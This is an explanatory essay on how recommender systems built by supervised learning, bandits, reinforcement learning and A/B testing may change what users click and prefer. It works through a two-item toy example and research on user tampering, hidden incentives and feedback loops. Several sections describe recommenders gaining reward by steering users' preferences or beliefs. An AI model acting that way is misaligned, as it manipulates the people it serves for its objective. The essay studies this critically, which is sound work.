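# How recommender systems can change what users want: supervised learning, bandits, reinforcement learning and A/B tests

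## What do recommenders learn, and what counts as changing a preference?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, order the rows of films on Netflix and Disney+, and pick the next video on YouTube. Nearly all of them base their choices on records of what people did with earlier recommendations. These choices may in turn change people, whose later behaviour becomes new data for the system.

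People disagree about how large that second effect is and whether the usual ways of building recommenders reward it. Some of the disagreement is about facts held inside companies. Some of it arises because "learning" can mean several different procedures and "changing a preference" can mean several different events.

### How a feed is made

Large platforms build their feeds in broadly the same way. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the process from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough procedure then cuts what remains from possibly millions of items to about 500 candidates. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. The numbers vary by platform. Bekavac and Mayer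 (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the pool for X's For You timeline at about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts.

The score is usually a weighted sum of predicted responses:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that this user will respond to this item in that way, and each weight w expresses how much the platform values the response. These responses are part of engagement, the observable behaviour a platform counts, which also includes watch time and return visits. The documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May lists fifteen actions, all predicted from the user's engagement history. The weights are positive for likes, reposts and shares, and negative for blocking, muting and reporting.

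Small changes in the weights can reorder a feed. According to an early analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite, the weights published alongside X's 2023 code counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. If only likes and replies count, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.235. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.227, so it ranks lower even though it is twice as likely to be liked. Outsiders can seldom check what weights a platform uses today. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's live code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company did not release.

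Platforms never score items on engagement alone. Thorburn and colleagues note that they also add terms such as the probability that an item is low-quality news. After scoring, the system re-ranks the whole list, for instance to keep one story from filling the screen. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a reason for re-ranking: less variety may be more engaging in the short term but spoil the experience over a longer period. Designers who correct for this are judging by hand how recommendations will affect the user later.

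The system then logs what it showed and what the user did, and the log becomes training data. *DRanker* (2026) describes this process for the model that ranks the Disney+ homepage. A daily job samples interactions from the service, keeps several months of history and produces hundreds of millions of training examples, and engineers retrain the models frequently during the week. *DIET* (2026) explains that in many industrial systems, each new version starts from the parameters of the last one and updates them on the accumulating logs. These logs record responses only to items that some earlier version of the system showed, which leaves a large gap in the data.

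### Prediction, trial and planning

A policy is the rule a recommender uses to pick items for a user, based on its data about that user. Engineers have three main ways to produce a policy, which differ in what the training rewards.

A supervised learner is a model fitted to logged data to predict a response, such as a click. The platform then ranks items by these predictions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) presents this as the typical modern design. The model is trained to predict accurately, so if people click an item 30% of the time, the correct prediction is 0.3. The platform favors clicks only afterwards, when it ranks the items with the highest predictions first.

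A bandit learns by trying options and observing the immediate reward. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler can find out which machine pays best only by playing them all. Similarly, a bandit recommender sometimes shows items about which it has little data. It does not plan for how a recommendation may affect the user's later behaviour.

Reinforcement learning, or RL, trains a policy to maximise reward summed over many steps, including reward that follows from changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the standard formulation. At each step the system is in a state, takes an action (recommends something), moves with some probability to a new state, and receives a reward such as a click. The aim is to make this total as large as possible on average:

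r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward now, r₂ is the reward at the next step, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one. With γ at 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a click now, and with γ at 0.5 it counts about a thousandth as much. At γ = 0 the objective is myopic, meaning that only the immediate response matters.

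Ideally, the "state" in this formulation would be the user's actual state, meaning whatever about the user determines future behaviour. In practice, the system has only a record of interactions from which to approximate it. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a table that counts a user's clicks by topic and by time window (the last hour, the last six hours, the last day). This approximation is sometimes poor.

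An A/B test is a randomised experiment that gives groups of users different versions of a system. The test itself doesn't train the system, but platforms use the results to decide which version to keep, so the measure they compare versions on influences which policies remain.

### Two items and ten impressions

A small invented example makes the differences easier to follow. A platform has two items to offer. Item A is an explainer: users click it with probability 0.5, and it leaves them as they were. Item B is a serial: a newcomer clicks it with probability 0.3, and anyone who has seen it once clicks it with probability 0.8. Each user gets ten impressions. (The letters have nothing to do with A/B tests.)

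Always showing the explainer yields 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks per user, while always showing the serial yields 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5. The serial gets 0.2 fewer expected clicks than the explainer on the first impression but 0.3 more on each of the next nine, so it is ahead after the second. Whether a recommender ends up showing the serial depends on how it learns.

The example is simpler than a real feed. Its users never get bored or leave the platform, and the user state records only whether the person has seen the serial before. This simplification is useful because it isolates how showing something now changes what the user will do with it later.

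### Four explanations for the same clicks

At least four different events can produce a log in which people click serials more than they used to, so the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 does not show that the serial created a preference.

The first is a change in taste, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) define formally in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences at each moment as a list of numbers that assigns a value to every possible item, and treat those preferences as one part of a larger internal state that determines long-run behaviour. A preference shift is a change in what the user would choose or value, and it can happen while everything else about the user stays the same.

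A changed belief or habit alters the other components. Someone who has watched one episode of a serial knows the characters and wants to find out what happened to them. Someone else opens the serial because it has appeared in the same place every evening for a week. Neither person necessarily values this serial, or serials in general, more than before. Kasirzadeh and Evans, however, use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This does little harm to their argument that a system could gain by altering any of them. The distinction matters more when the question is whether a user has lost or gained something, because a false belief can be corrected in a way that a taste can't.

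A platform's average click rate can change without any user's preferences changing, because the mix of users can change. Suppose half of a platform's users click serials with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8, so the average is 0.5. The platform fills the feed with serials, and half of the users who rarely click them leave. The average among those who remain rises to 0.6. Krueger and colleagues, whose work Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's input data, including its users, caused by the system's own outputs. The term covers both attracting people who are easier to serve and altering the people already there. Researchers can tell these apart by following the same individuals over time, but not from an average click rate.

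In the remaining case, the user already had the taste and the system has only now detected it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) models this mechanism in connection with a field experiment on a short-video platform. If the system's estimate of a user's taste for a category is too low, it shows little of that category, the user has few chances to respond, and the estimate stays low because there is little data to correct it. If an outside intervention then puts the category into the feed, the user responds, the next update raises the estimate, and the system recommends much more of the category. Clicks on it rise and stay up after the intervention ends. In the model, the user had this taste from the start, although the lasting rise in clicks looks very much like persuasion to an outside observer.

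Users can also make discoveries, and this case is the closest to the two-item example. Suppose two newcomers each click the serial with probability 0.3 at first and 0.8 after one showing. One had no liking for serials until the first episode gave her one. The other would have enjoyed this serial at any time in the past ten years, but couldn't tell from the title and thumbnail what it was. Showing the serial created a taste in the first woman and uncovered an existing one in the second, yet their click probabilities are identical at every impression. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases, because the log never records what each woman would have chosen beforehand had she known what the serial was like.

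To help distinguish ignorance from a change in preference, a platform could show some newcomers a full description or a trailer before their first impression. If their click rate starts near 0.8, ignorance explains most of the original 0.3. The distinction will not always be sharp, because some tastes, such as those for opera or strong cheese, may need exposure before there is any fact about whether a person has them.

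Two users with identical records can have different interests, even before any preference has changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each received the same three articles about politics at their university and clicked all three. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender represents both students by the same state, but Alice is more likely to read a subsequent article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable to their model for the interests that observed behaviour does not capture. An arrow from past recommendations to this variable represents the possible influence of recommendations on those interests, and another arrow runs from the variable to future clicks. A platform can observe the influence only through those clicks.

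### Causing, having an incentive, manipulating

A system can change a user's preferences without being designed or trained to do so. Carroll and colleagues assume that every recommender policy influences its users' preferences to some degree. A newspaper's front page and a librarian's display table also influence what readers prefer. In the example, a recommender that chose between the two items by coin toss would turn almost every newcomer into a follower of the serial within ten impressions.

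An incentive exists when some behaviour would raise the measured objective, whether or not the learner finds that behaviour. If the platform's objective is total clicks over the ten impressions, turning a newcomer into a follower adds 2.5 clicks. If the objective is only the next click, it adds nothing, because any newcomer is more likely to click the explainer than the serial. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that systems optimised over a long horizon have a direct incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They also cite simulations in which myopic systems moved users in systematically undesirable ways, so removing the incentive does not guarantee that users' preferences will stay the same.

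Manipulation is harder to define, because the word carries a judgement about how an influence works or whose purposes it serves. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a narrower term, user tampering, for when an RL recommender influences a user's opinions or preferences as a means to later reward. Their definition depends on the role the influence plays in the policy, not on whether the user would object to it. If a policy shows people a good first episode to win them over to a serial and get later clicks, that could meet the definition, though few viewers would call it manipulation. Most would call it manipulation if the episode worked by frightening people with a falsehood.

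Many preference changes are welcome. People come to like a new genre, take up gardening or go off a comedian, and many of them would thank whoever prompted the change. Carroll and colleagues accept that not all shifts are unwanted, but they object that engagement measures assign no value to a shift, good or bad. A system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged. Giving someone a lasting love of chamber music would raise the score only through the clicks it produced.

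### Russell's claim

The best-known claim that recommenders change people, and do so because their objective rewards it, is in *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. Russell writes that social media algorithms typically aim to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. He argues that the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show items the user already likes, because the system can then show a predictable user items they will probably click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. Among the consequences he lists are the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of NATO and the European Union.

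Predictability alone is worth little to a platform, since a user who never clicks anything is perfectly predictable and brings in no money. The platform earns money from a user when it can find something that he or she is nearly certain to click. In the two-item example, predictability and the chance of a click happen to rise together. The best guess about a newcomer and the serial is "no click", which is wrong 30% of the time, while the best guess about a follower is "click", which is wrong 20% of the time. Carroll and colleagues, a group that includes Russell, more carefully describe some preferences as easier to satisfy. They suggest that this might be because a platform may hold more content for some preferences than for others, and because strong preferences may produce more engagement than neutral ones.

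There is much less evidence for the step from there to political extremism. In written testimony for a US Senate hearing in July 2023, reproduced in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell based it on "common sense". For the main claim, that recommenders learn to manipulate users through long-term behaviour change, he cited theoretical analysis and simulations. He also told the senators that nobody outside the companies could run the large-scale experiments needed to test it, and blamed the companies' secrecy. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, he listed the gradual modification of "people's preferences and personalities" among the risks of current systems, without that qualification. The paper he had co-written the year before was more cautious, noting that the extent of undesirable and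 manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured.

Russell called polarisation an unintended by-product on a World Economic Forum podcast around the time of his BBC Reith Lectures, and described the evidence as suggestive rather than conclusive. He said that this sort of algorithm does not know that human beings exist, and that to the algorithm each person is "simply a click history" of perhaps the last hundred or thousand interactions. The policy maps that history to the next item, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the long-term rate of clicking.

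The passage in *Human Compatible* does not include the word "long-term", and that omission matters. The book defines click-through as the probability of a click on the items now on the screen, and a platform can pursue that with a supervised model trained only to predict accurately. Kasirzadeh and Evans read Russell's worry as one about RL, where the objective explicitly includes later clicks. On that reading, his argument applies most directly to systems that plan ahead, and it needs further support before it applies to a plain click predictor.

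## Does a plain supervised learner steer its users?

The standard reply to Russell's claim, when the recommender is a plain supervised learner, is that training a click predictor on logged data does not reward it for changing anyone. This is largely correct, but it does not address how the resulting system affects people.

### The no-incentive argument

To train a supervised learner, engineers adjust its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions lie from the logged responses. With squared error, the loss is

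L(θ) = average over the log of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

Here xᵢ describes a user and an item, yᵢ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and f(xᵢ; θ) is the click probability that the model predicts with parameters θ. Training computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The parameters enter the formula only through the prediction. The x's and y's are records of past events, so training treats them as constants, and the gradient has no term for the effect of a prediction on what somebody clicks later. The usual theory also assumes that the log entries are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which rules out such an effect.

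In the two-item example, followers of the serial are easier to predict than newcomers. The best possible forecast has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a follower offered the serial, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for a newcomer offered the serial, and 0.25 for anyone offered the explainer. If a predictor overstated a newcomer's chance of clicking the serial as, say, 0.6, the platform would rank the serial first, newcomers would become followers, and the predictor's future errors would be smaller. But on the existing log, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.21 + (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.30. Training therefore pushes the forecast back down to 0.3, because the loss doesn't include the smaller errors on future followers.

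Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish an absent incentive from a hidden one. The incentive to change users is absent if the data are independent draws. When the system keeps learning from users it has already affected, changing them would improve its later scores, so the incentive is present. It is hidden if the learner does not act on it.

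Researchers built a small test of whether a learner would change its future data to make prediction easier. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each at any single step is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes all the variation from the other number at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to make this trade. Many did when the researchers added an outer loop that copied the best-scoring learners. This matters for A/B testing, which also selects the versions that score best.

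### Which premises hold in practice

The argument assumes that the data do not depend on the model, that the target is the immediate response, and that nobody chooses between models based on their later results.

On a large platform, the data do depend on the model, because engineers keep retraining it on logs that earlier versions helped to produce. Retraining alone does not reward steering, because each round treats the log as fixed, so the gradient still ignores how the model's recommendations will affect users' later behavior. But the system's influence on users can accumulate from one round to the next.

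The premise of an immediate target holds for a click predictor but fails for models that predict long-run outcomes, such as whether a user will still be active next month. The premise about selection fails when a company runs competing versions for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement. In either case, a system can be rewarded for changing its users, even if all its models are supervised learners.

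### Two predictors for the same two items

Suppose all three premises hold, and the platform trains a predictor whose inputs include whether the user has seen the serial before. For a newcomer, it predicts a click probability of 0.5 for the explainer and 0.3 for the serial, so the platform shows the explainer. The user remains a newcomer and sees the explainer at every impression, for a total of 5.0 expected clicks. For someone who already follows the serial, it predicts 0.8 for the serial, so the platform shows the serial. The platform therefore shows the serial to users who already have a taste for it but never creates that taste in newcomers.

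Now remove the viewing history from the inputs. The training log comes from a trial period in which the platform chose between the items by coin toss at each of ten impressions. A typical user saw the serial five times, once as a newcomer and four times as a follower. The history-blind predictor can only average over these impressions, so its estimate for the serial is

(1 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.70

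This accurately summarizes the log but is far too high for a newcomer. Since 0.70 exceeds 0.5, the platform shows the serial to everyone. Each newcomer becomes a follower after one impression, and expected clicks rise to 7.5.

Neither predictor was rewarded for changing users, but the one with less information led the platform to change all of them. This happened because of how the platform collected its data. If the trial had lasted only two impressions per user, the estimate for the serial would have been 0.425 and the platform would have shown the explainer. With three impressions, the estimate is 0.508, just high enough to rank the serial first.

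Adding the user's history to the inputs does not always prevent this. If newcomers clicked the serial with probability 0.55 instead of 0.3, the history-aware predictor would also put the serial first, because it would then be the better choice for the next click, and this would turn everyone into a follower. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They add that having no incentive to change them is often preferable, since a system that protected existing preferences might block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

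### Retraining when tastes stay fixed

Once the platform shows only the serial, its next log contains no impressions of the explainer and therefore no new evidence about it. One serial impression in ten goes to a newcomer, so the retrained estimate is (0.3 + 9 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.75. The earlier forecast of 0.70 now looks slightly low to an engineer, but the predictor has become more accurate about users it changed.

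The same thing can happen when nobody's tastes change, because the platform can only record responses to what it shows. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) illustrates this with a toy film recommender that learns from ratings of its own recommendations. The recommender wrongly estimates that two users have the same preferences, so it recommends the same films to both. A version that recommends films at random avoids this mistake.

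*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the process for communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Each user gets a fixed benefit from each item and can judge most of that benefit before choosing. Users also favour items near the top of the list. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that ranks items by their true benefit. They trained the systems either once or at every step.

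The researchers measured how alike users' behaviour had become by pairing each user with the most similar other user and calculating the share of items chosen by either that both had chosen. After a single round of training, this overlap rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one and kept rising, without a matching gain in benefit. Users who got less benefit generally had more overlap with their nearest neighbour. The simulation assumes that the benefit a user would get from each item is fixed, so only choices change. Someone reading a log of those choices would see users growing more alike and could easily mistake this for converging tastes.

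Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, based more of their simulation on real behaviour. They gave 4,000 to 8,000 simulated residents per area the daily schedules of real people, taken from phone location records in Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco. On each trip for food, a resident either followed a recommendation or went where the real person had gone. The recommender retrained every week on the previous four months of visits, for about three simulated years. The researchers also ran a control version that trained only once, to isolate the effect of retraining.

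At least a fifth of food venues ended up with no visits from simulated residents, in every area and under each of the four main algorithms. Retraining accounted for more than half of this loss. A venue that receives no visits drops out of the recent data, and the recommender then stops suggesting it. The algorithm that best predicted past visits also left residents 15–21% more segregated by income than in reality, measured by who shared venues with whom. No simulated resident came to like or dislike a restaurant, so these results too concern only choices. They also depend on the adoption rule, because real diners who dislike the suggestions can stop following them.

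The third simulation is harder to classify. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, started from Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records and simulated two years of eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user chooses from the recommended list rather than independently. On the Amazon data, one recommender, SpectralCF, raised the Gini coefficient of total purchases from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. (The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all sales.) Recommendations can make an item more appealing by raising its popularity, but being shown an item does not itself make a user like it, so the model is mainly about choices.

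Barlacchi and colleagues found that simulations with heavier use of recommendations often ended with more varied individual consumption, especially on Last.fm. But individual variety fell over time at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, so recommendations cannot be the only cause. When the simulated users choose for themselves, 80% of the items they consider are ones that are already popular or that they have chosen before, and this habit would narrow their consumption even without a recommender.

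### Where retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They count recommendations that shape preferences as another case.

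Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when the platform deploys the model with parameters θ. Retraining fits the next model to the data produced under the current one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, meaning that it is the best predictor of the data its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models can differ, using the example of a biased coin whose outcome depends partly on the forecast.

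Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. Retraining settles at a forecast of about 0.722, where the forecast equals the chance of heads. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error after deployment is 0.75, even though the chance of heads is then only 0.725. Overstating the chance adds a small error but makes the coin more predictable, and the expected squared error falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

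The forecast of 0.75 matches the behaviour Russell describes, because it gains accuracy by making the coin more predictable. Ordinary retraining does not produce that forecast, but it still influences the coin, which comes up heads 72.2% of the time instead of the 70% it would under a neutral forecast of one half.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β. It must also be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. Finally, the data must not react too strongly to changes in the model. If the data distribution moves by at most ε per unit change in the parameters, then ε must be less than γ/β. Under these conditions, the distance to the stable point shrinks by at least a constant factor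 each round. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee disappears if any of the three conditions fails. For instance, if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

Feeds can easily break the condition on how strongly the data react, because a tiny change in one score can change which item comes first. As a result, the history-blind predictor in the two-item example has two stable outcomes with the same users, items and training method, depending on the log it starts from. If it starts from the ten-impression log and gets new users each round, its estimate for the serial settles at 0.75 and the platform turns every user into a follower. If it starts from the two-impression log, its estimate is 0.425, so the platform shows the explainer, collects no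 more data on the serial and changes nobody.

A stable point can also be a bad one for the platform. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest loss after deployment. A platform that retrains often is therefore not necessarily gradually optimising its effect on users, even if its only goal is accuracy.

The theory does not distinguish changed tastes from changed choices. D(θ) describes the data that result from deployment, whether people's preferences changed, they clicked what was on top, or some of them left. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. That assumption fails for people with lasting habits or memories, such as someone who keeps following the serial after the platform stops promoting it.

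### Retraining when tastes move

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in each item as a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike. The user either clicks on a recommendation or doesn't, and their interest then changes in response. The paper calls a user's interests weakly degenerate if, over unlimited time, they keep reaching points arbitrarily far from where they started, even if they return in between. Interests are strongly degenerate if they move away without limit and do not keep returning.

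For an item shown repeatedly, weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if each step is also limited in size and interest that is already extreme tends to become more extreme by at least a minimum amount per step. Some people's interests may not behave this way. In the simplest version, the next level of interest is (1 + k) times the current level plus a constant. If k is positive, interest almost always grows exponentially, but if k is between −2 and 0, it settles at a fixed level however often the item appears. The value of k depends on the user, and the researchers assumed it rather than measuring it.

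They then simulated 5,000 steps in which a recommender showed five of 100 items at each step to a user with self-reinforcing interests. One recommender, the "oracle", knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five items that interested the user most. It acts as a perfectly accurate click predictor would, and it does not plan ahead. Both the items it showed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five. An "optimal oracle", which picked the items whose appeal would grow fastest, got the most clicks over the long run and changed the user's interests much faster. In this model, the user's interests narrowed even without an incentive to steer, and such an incentive could speed up the change.

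Two bandit algorithms moved users' interests more slowly than either oracle did. Random recommendation was slowest, but it too eventually drove interests to extremes. A little random noise in the oracle's scores sped up the drift, because it helped the system find items whose appeal grew faster, while more noise slowed the drift. The most effective remedy was a catalogue that kept growing, combined with continued random exploration, so that no item had to appear indefinitely. Under both oracles, a growing catalogue slowed the drift but did not stop it.

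*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the idea to platforms that generate their content. Users select among a model's outputs, the platform retrains the model on their selections, and the users' preferences shift part of the way towards what the model produces. The effect of exposure on tastes is built into the equations, so tastes change without the model having to plan for it.

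In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight describes a model of taste that he published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. In the model, enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity, then falls as the listener tires of it. One curator treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality, although its own earlier recommendations partly determine how familiar listeners are with each style. Its predictions can become extremely accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way, because its recommendations keep producing the boredom it predicts. Another curator accounts for familiarity perfectly but plans only a short way ahead, so it stops recommending unfamiliar music before people have had time to like it.

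Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that the first curator's exploration rate eventually falls to zero. Knight also ran 1,000 simulated trials to check his proofs. Moderate errors in the curator's predictions improved listeners' long-run welfare because they gave listeners a break from overplayed music and exposed them to unfamiliar music, but large errors reduced welfare.

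Knight's concern is partly the reverse of Russell's, because the curators in his model also fail to bring about changes in taste that listeners would have welcomed. The history-aware predictor in the two-item example has the same fault if the serial is worth watching, since it never shows newcomers an episode. A small amount of noise helps listeners in Knight's model but speeds up the drift in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. The results differ largely because Knight assumes that listeners get bored with what they hear too often, while Jiang and colleagues assume that a user only becomes keener on the items he or she keeps clicking.

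## What changes when the system is a bandit that experiments on users?

Unlike a supervised learner, which fits the log its engineers give it, a bandit adds to the log by experimenting on users. If seeing an item once can change a user, as seeing the serial does in the two-item example, the experiment may alter the preference it measures.

### Estimate, explore, update

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a news site that picks a headline for each visitor to get as many clicks as possible. The site observes whether the visitor clicks that headline, but not whether they would have clicked a different one. It therefore has to try headlines to learn how good they are, and it loses clicks whenever it tries a weak one.

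One of the simplest bandit rules, epsilon-greedy, handles this with a small exploration probability ε, such as 0.1. At each impression, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It looks up each item's average reward so far.
2. With probability 1 − ε it shows the item with the highest average, and with probability ε it shows an item picked at random.
3. It observes the reward r and updates the average for the item it showed: new average = old average + (r − old average) / n, where n is the number of times it has now shown that item.

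Another common rule, UCB (upper confidence bound), explores more selectively. It always shows the item with the highest value of average + √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the system has shown that item. The second term is large when n is small, so UCB keeps trying rarely shown items until it has enough data to rule them out.

A contextual bandit also uses information about the user. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes one designed for the news module on Yahoo's front page. Before each choice, the algorithm uses features of the user and of every available article to estimate the chance of a click. On a log of more than 33 million events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored these features.

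### The assumption of fixed rewards

The usual guarantees for these rules assume that an item's chance of earning a reward does not depend on what the system showed before. In Slivkins's example, each visitor is an independent draw from an unchanging population, so a headline's click probability is the same in every round. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) points out that this assumption excludes any effect of recommendations on preferences, and that the whole purpose of advertising is to have such an effect.

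A contextual bandit only partly relaxes the assumption. It allows newcomers and followers of the serial to have different click probabilities, but it treats the user's current features as given. Its update rule does not account for whether an earlier recommendation turned a newcomer into a follower.

The evaluation can rest on the same assumption. Li and colleagues tested their algorithm by replaying recorded traffic, a method they justify for independent interactions. They suggest that independence may be reasonable across different users. It is less reasonable for one person's repeated visits. The 12.5% gain is therefore a gain in immediate clicks, and it doesn't show whether the chosen articles changed what readers clicked later.

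### The serial under two bandits

Suppose a bandit keeps separate averages for each user but ignores the order in which the user saw things. It starts by trying each item twice. The explainer's expected average is 0.5, and the serial's is (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55, because the user is a newcomer to the serial at the first showing and a follower at the second. If the averages match these expectations, the bandit switches to the serial. Each further showing moves the serial's average closer to 0.8, so the bandit keeps showing it. The user makes 6.9 expected clicks over the ten impressions, compared with 5.0 if the platform had shown only the explainer.

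Averages from two trials are noisy, so the serial's average would be higher than the explainer's for about a third of users, equal for two-fifths and lower for the remaining quarter. All of these users became followers at the first trial, whichever item had the higher average afterwards. If the bandit had tried each item only once, the expected averages would have been 0.5 for the explainer and 0.3 for the serial, and it would have gone back to showing the explainer to people who now preferred the serial.

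Now take a contextual bandit that sees the user's history and has already learned all the click probabilities correctly. For a newcomer, its best choice is the explainer. It explores 10% of the time, though, and half of that exploration lands on the serial, so a newcomer has a 5% chance of seeing the serial at each impression. The share of newcomers who see it at least once within ten impressions is

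1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

and within fifty impressions it is 92%. The history-aware click predictor in the previous section, with the same estimates, converted nobody. Exploration makes the difference: it changes the user, the user's recorded history changes, and the bandit then shows the serial because that is now the better choice for the next click.

This exploration lowers expected clicks from 0.50 to 0.49 on each impression shown to a newcomer, but it raises the expected total over ten impressions from 5.0 to about 5.5, because some newcomers become followers. The bandit's calculations do not include that gain as a benefit of exploring.

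A platform could explore less as its estimates improve, and Slivkins gives a schedule for doing so. A news site still needs to explore because, as Li and colleagues note, editors keep adding articles and many visitors have no history.

Exploration can also slow a change in tastes. Jiang and colleagues simulated two bandits, UCB and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the items with the highest draws. Both bandits narrowed the user's interests as the oracles did, but more slowly. With larger catalogues of up to 10,000 items, the bandits changed the user even more slowly because they had more items to try, while the oracles changed the user faster. UCB was the slowest of the learning systems because it had to show every new item at least once.

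These results are compatible with the two-item example. In that example, one showing of the serial has a large effect on a newcomer, who would otherwise never see it. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, one showing moves interest in an item by at most 0.01, so spreading showings across many items keeps any single interest from building up.

### Between prediction and planning

Like an RL system, a bandit acts and adapts, but it credits each action only with the immediate response. If it shows a newcomer the serial, it credits that choice with an expected 0.3 clicks. If the newcomer becomes a follower, it credits the extra clicks to later choices.

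Krueger and colleagues would therefore call the incentive to change users present but normally hidden. However, they found that setting the discount factor to zero does not always make a learner myopic.

This protection also depends on what the designer counts as reward. Nadkarni and colleagues built a bandit whose goal is to increase the share of people who favour a chosen item. In their model, a person who likes a recommendation adds weight to the population's preference for that item, and a person who dislikes it adds weight to the alternative. The best policy therefore sometimes recommends the item a person likes less. Suppose the chosen item is item 1, and someone who already favours it would like it 60% of the time but would like item 2 only 20% of the time. Recommending item 1 strengthens support for item 1 with probability 0.6, but recommending item 2 does so with probability 0.8,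 because that is the chance the person dislikes item 2. The bandit can do this without planning ahead, because its objective at each step is already a change in preferences.

### Regret when users react

Theorists judge a bandit by its regret, which is the reward it loses by not knowing the best option from the start. With fixed rewards, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

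Here μ* is the average reward of the best item, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average rewards of the items the algorithm showed. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, which means the algorithm is learning.

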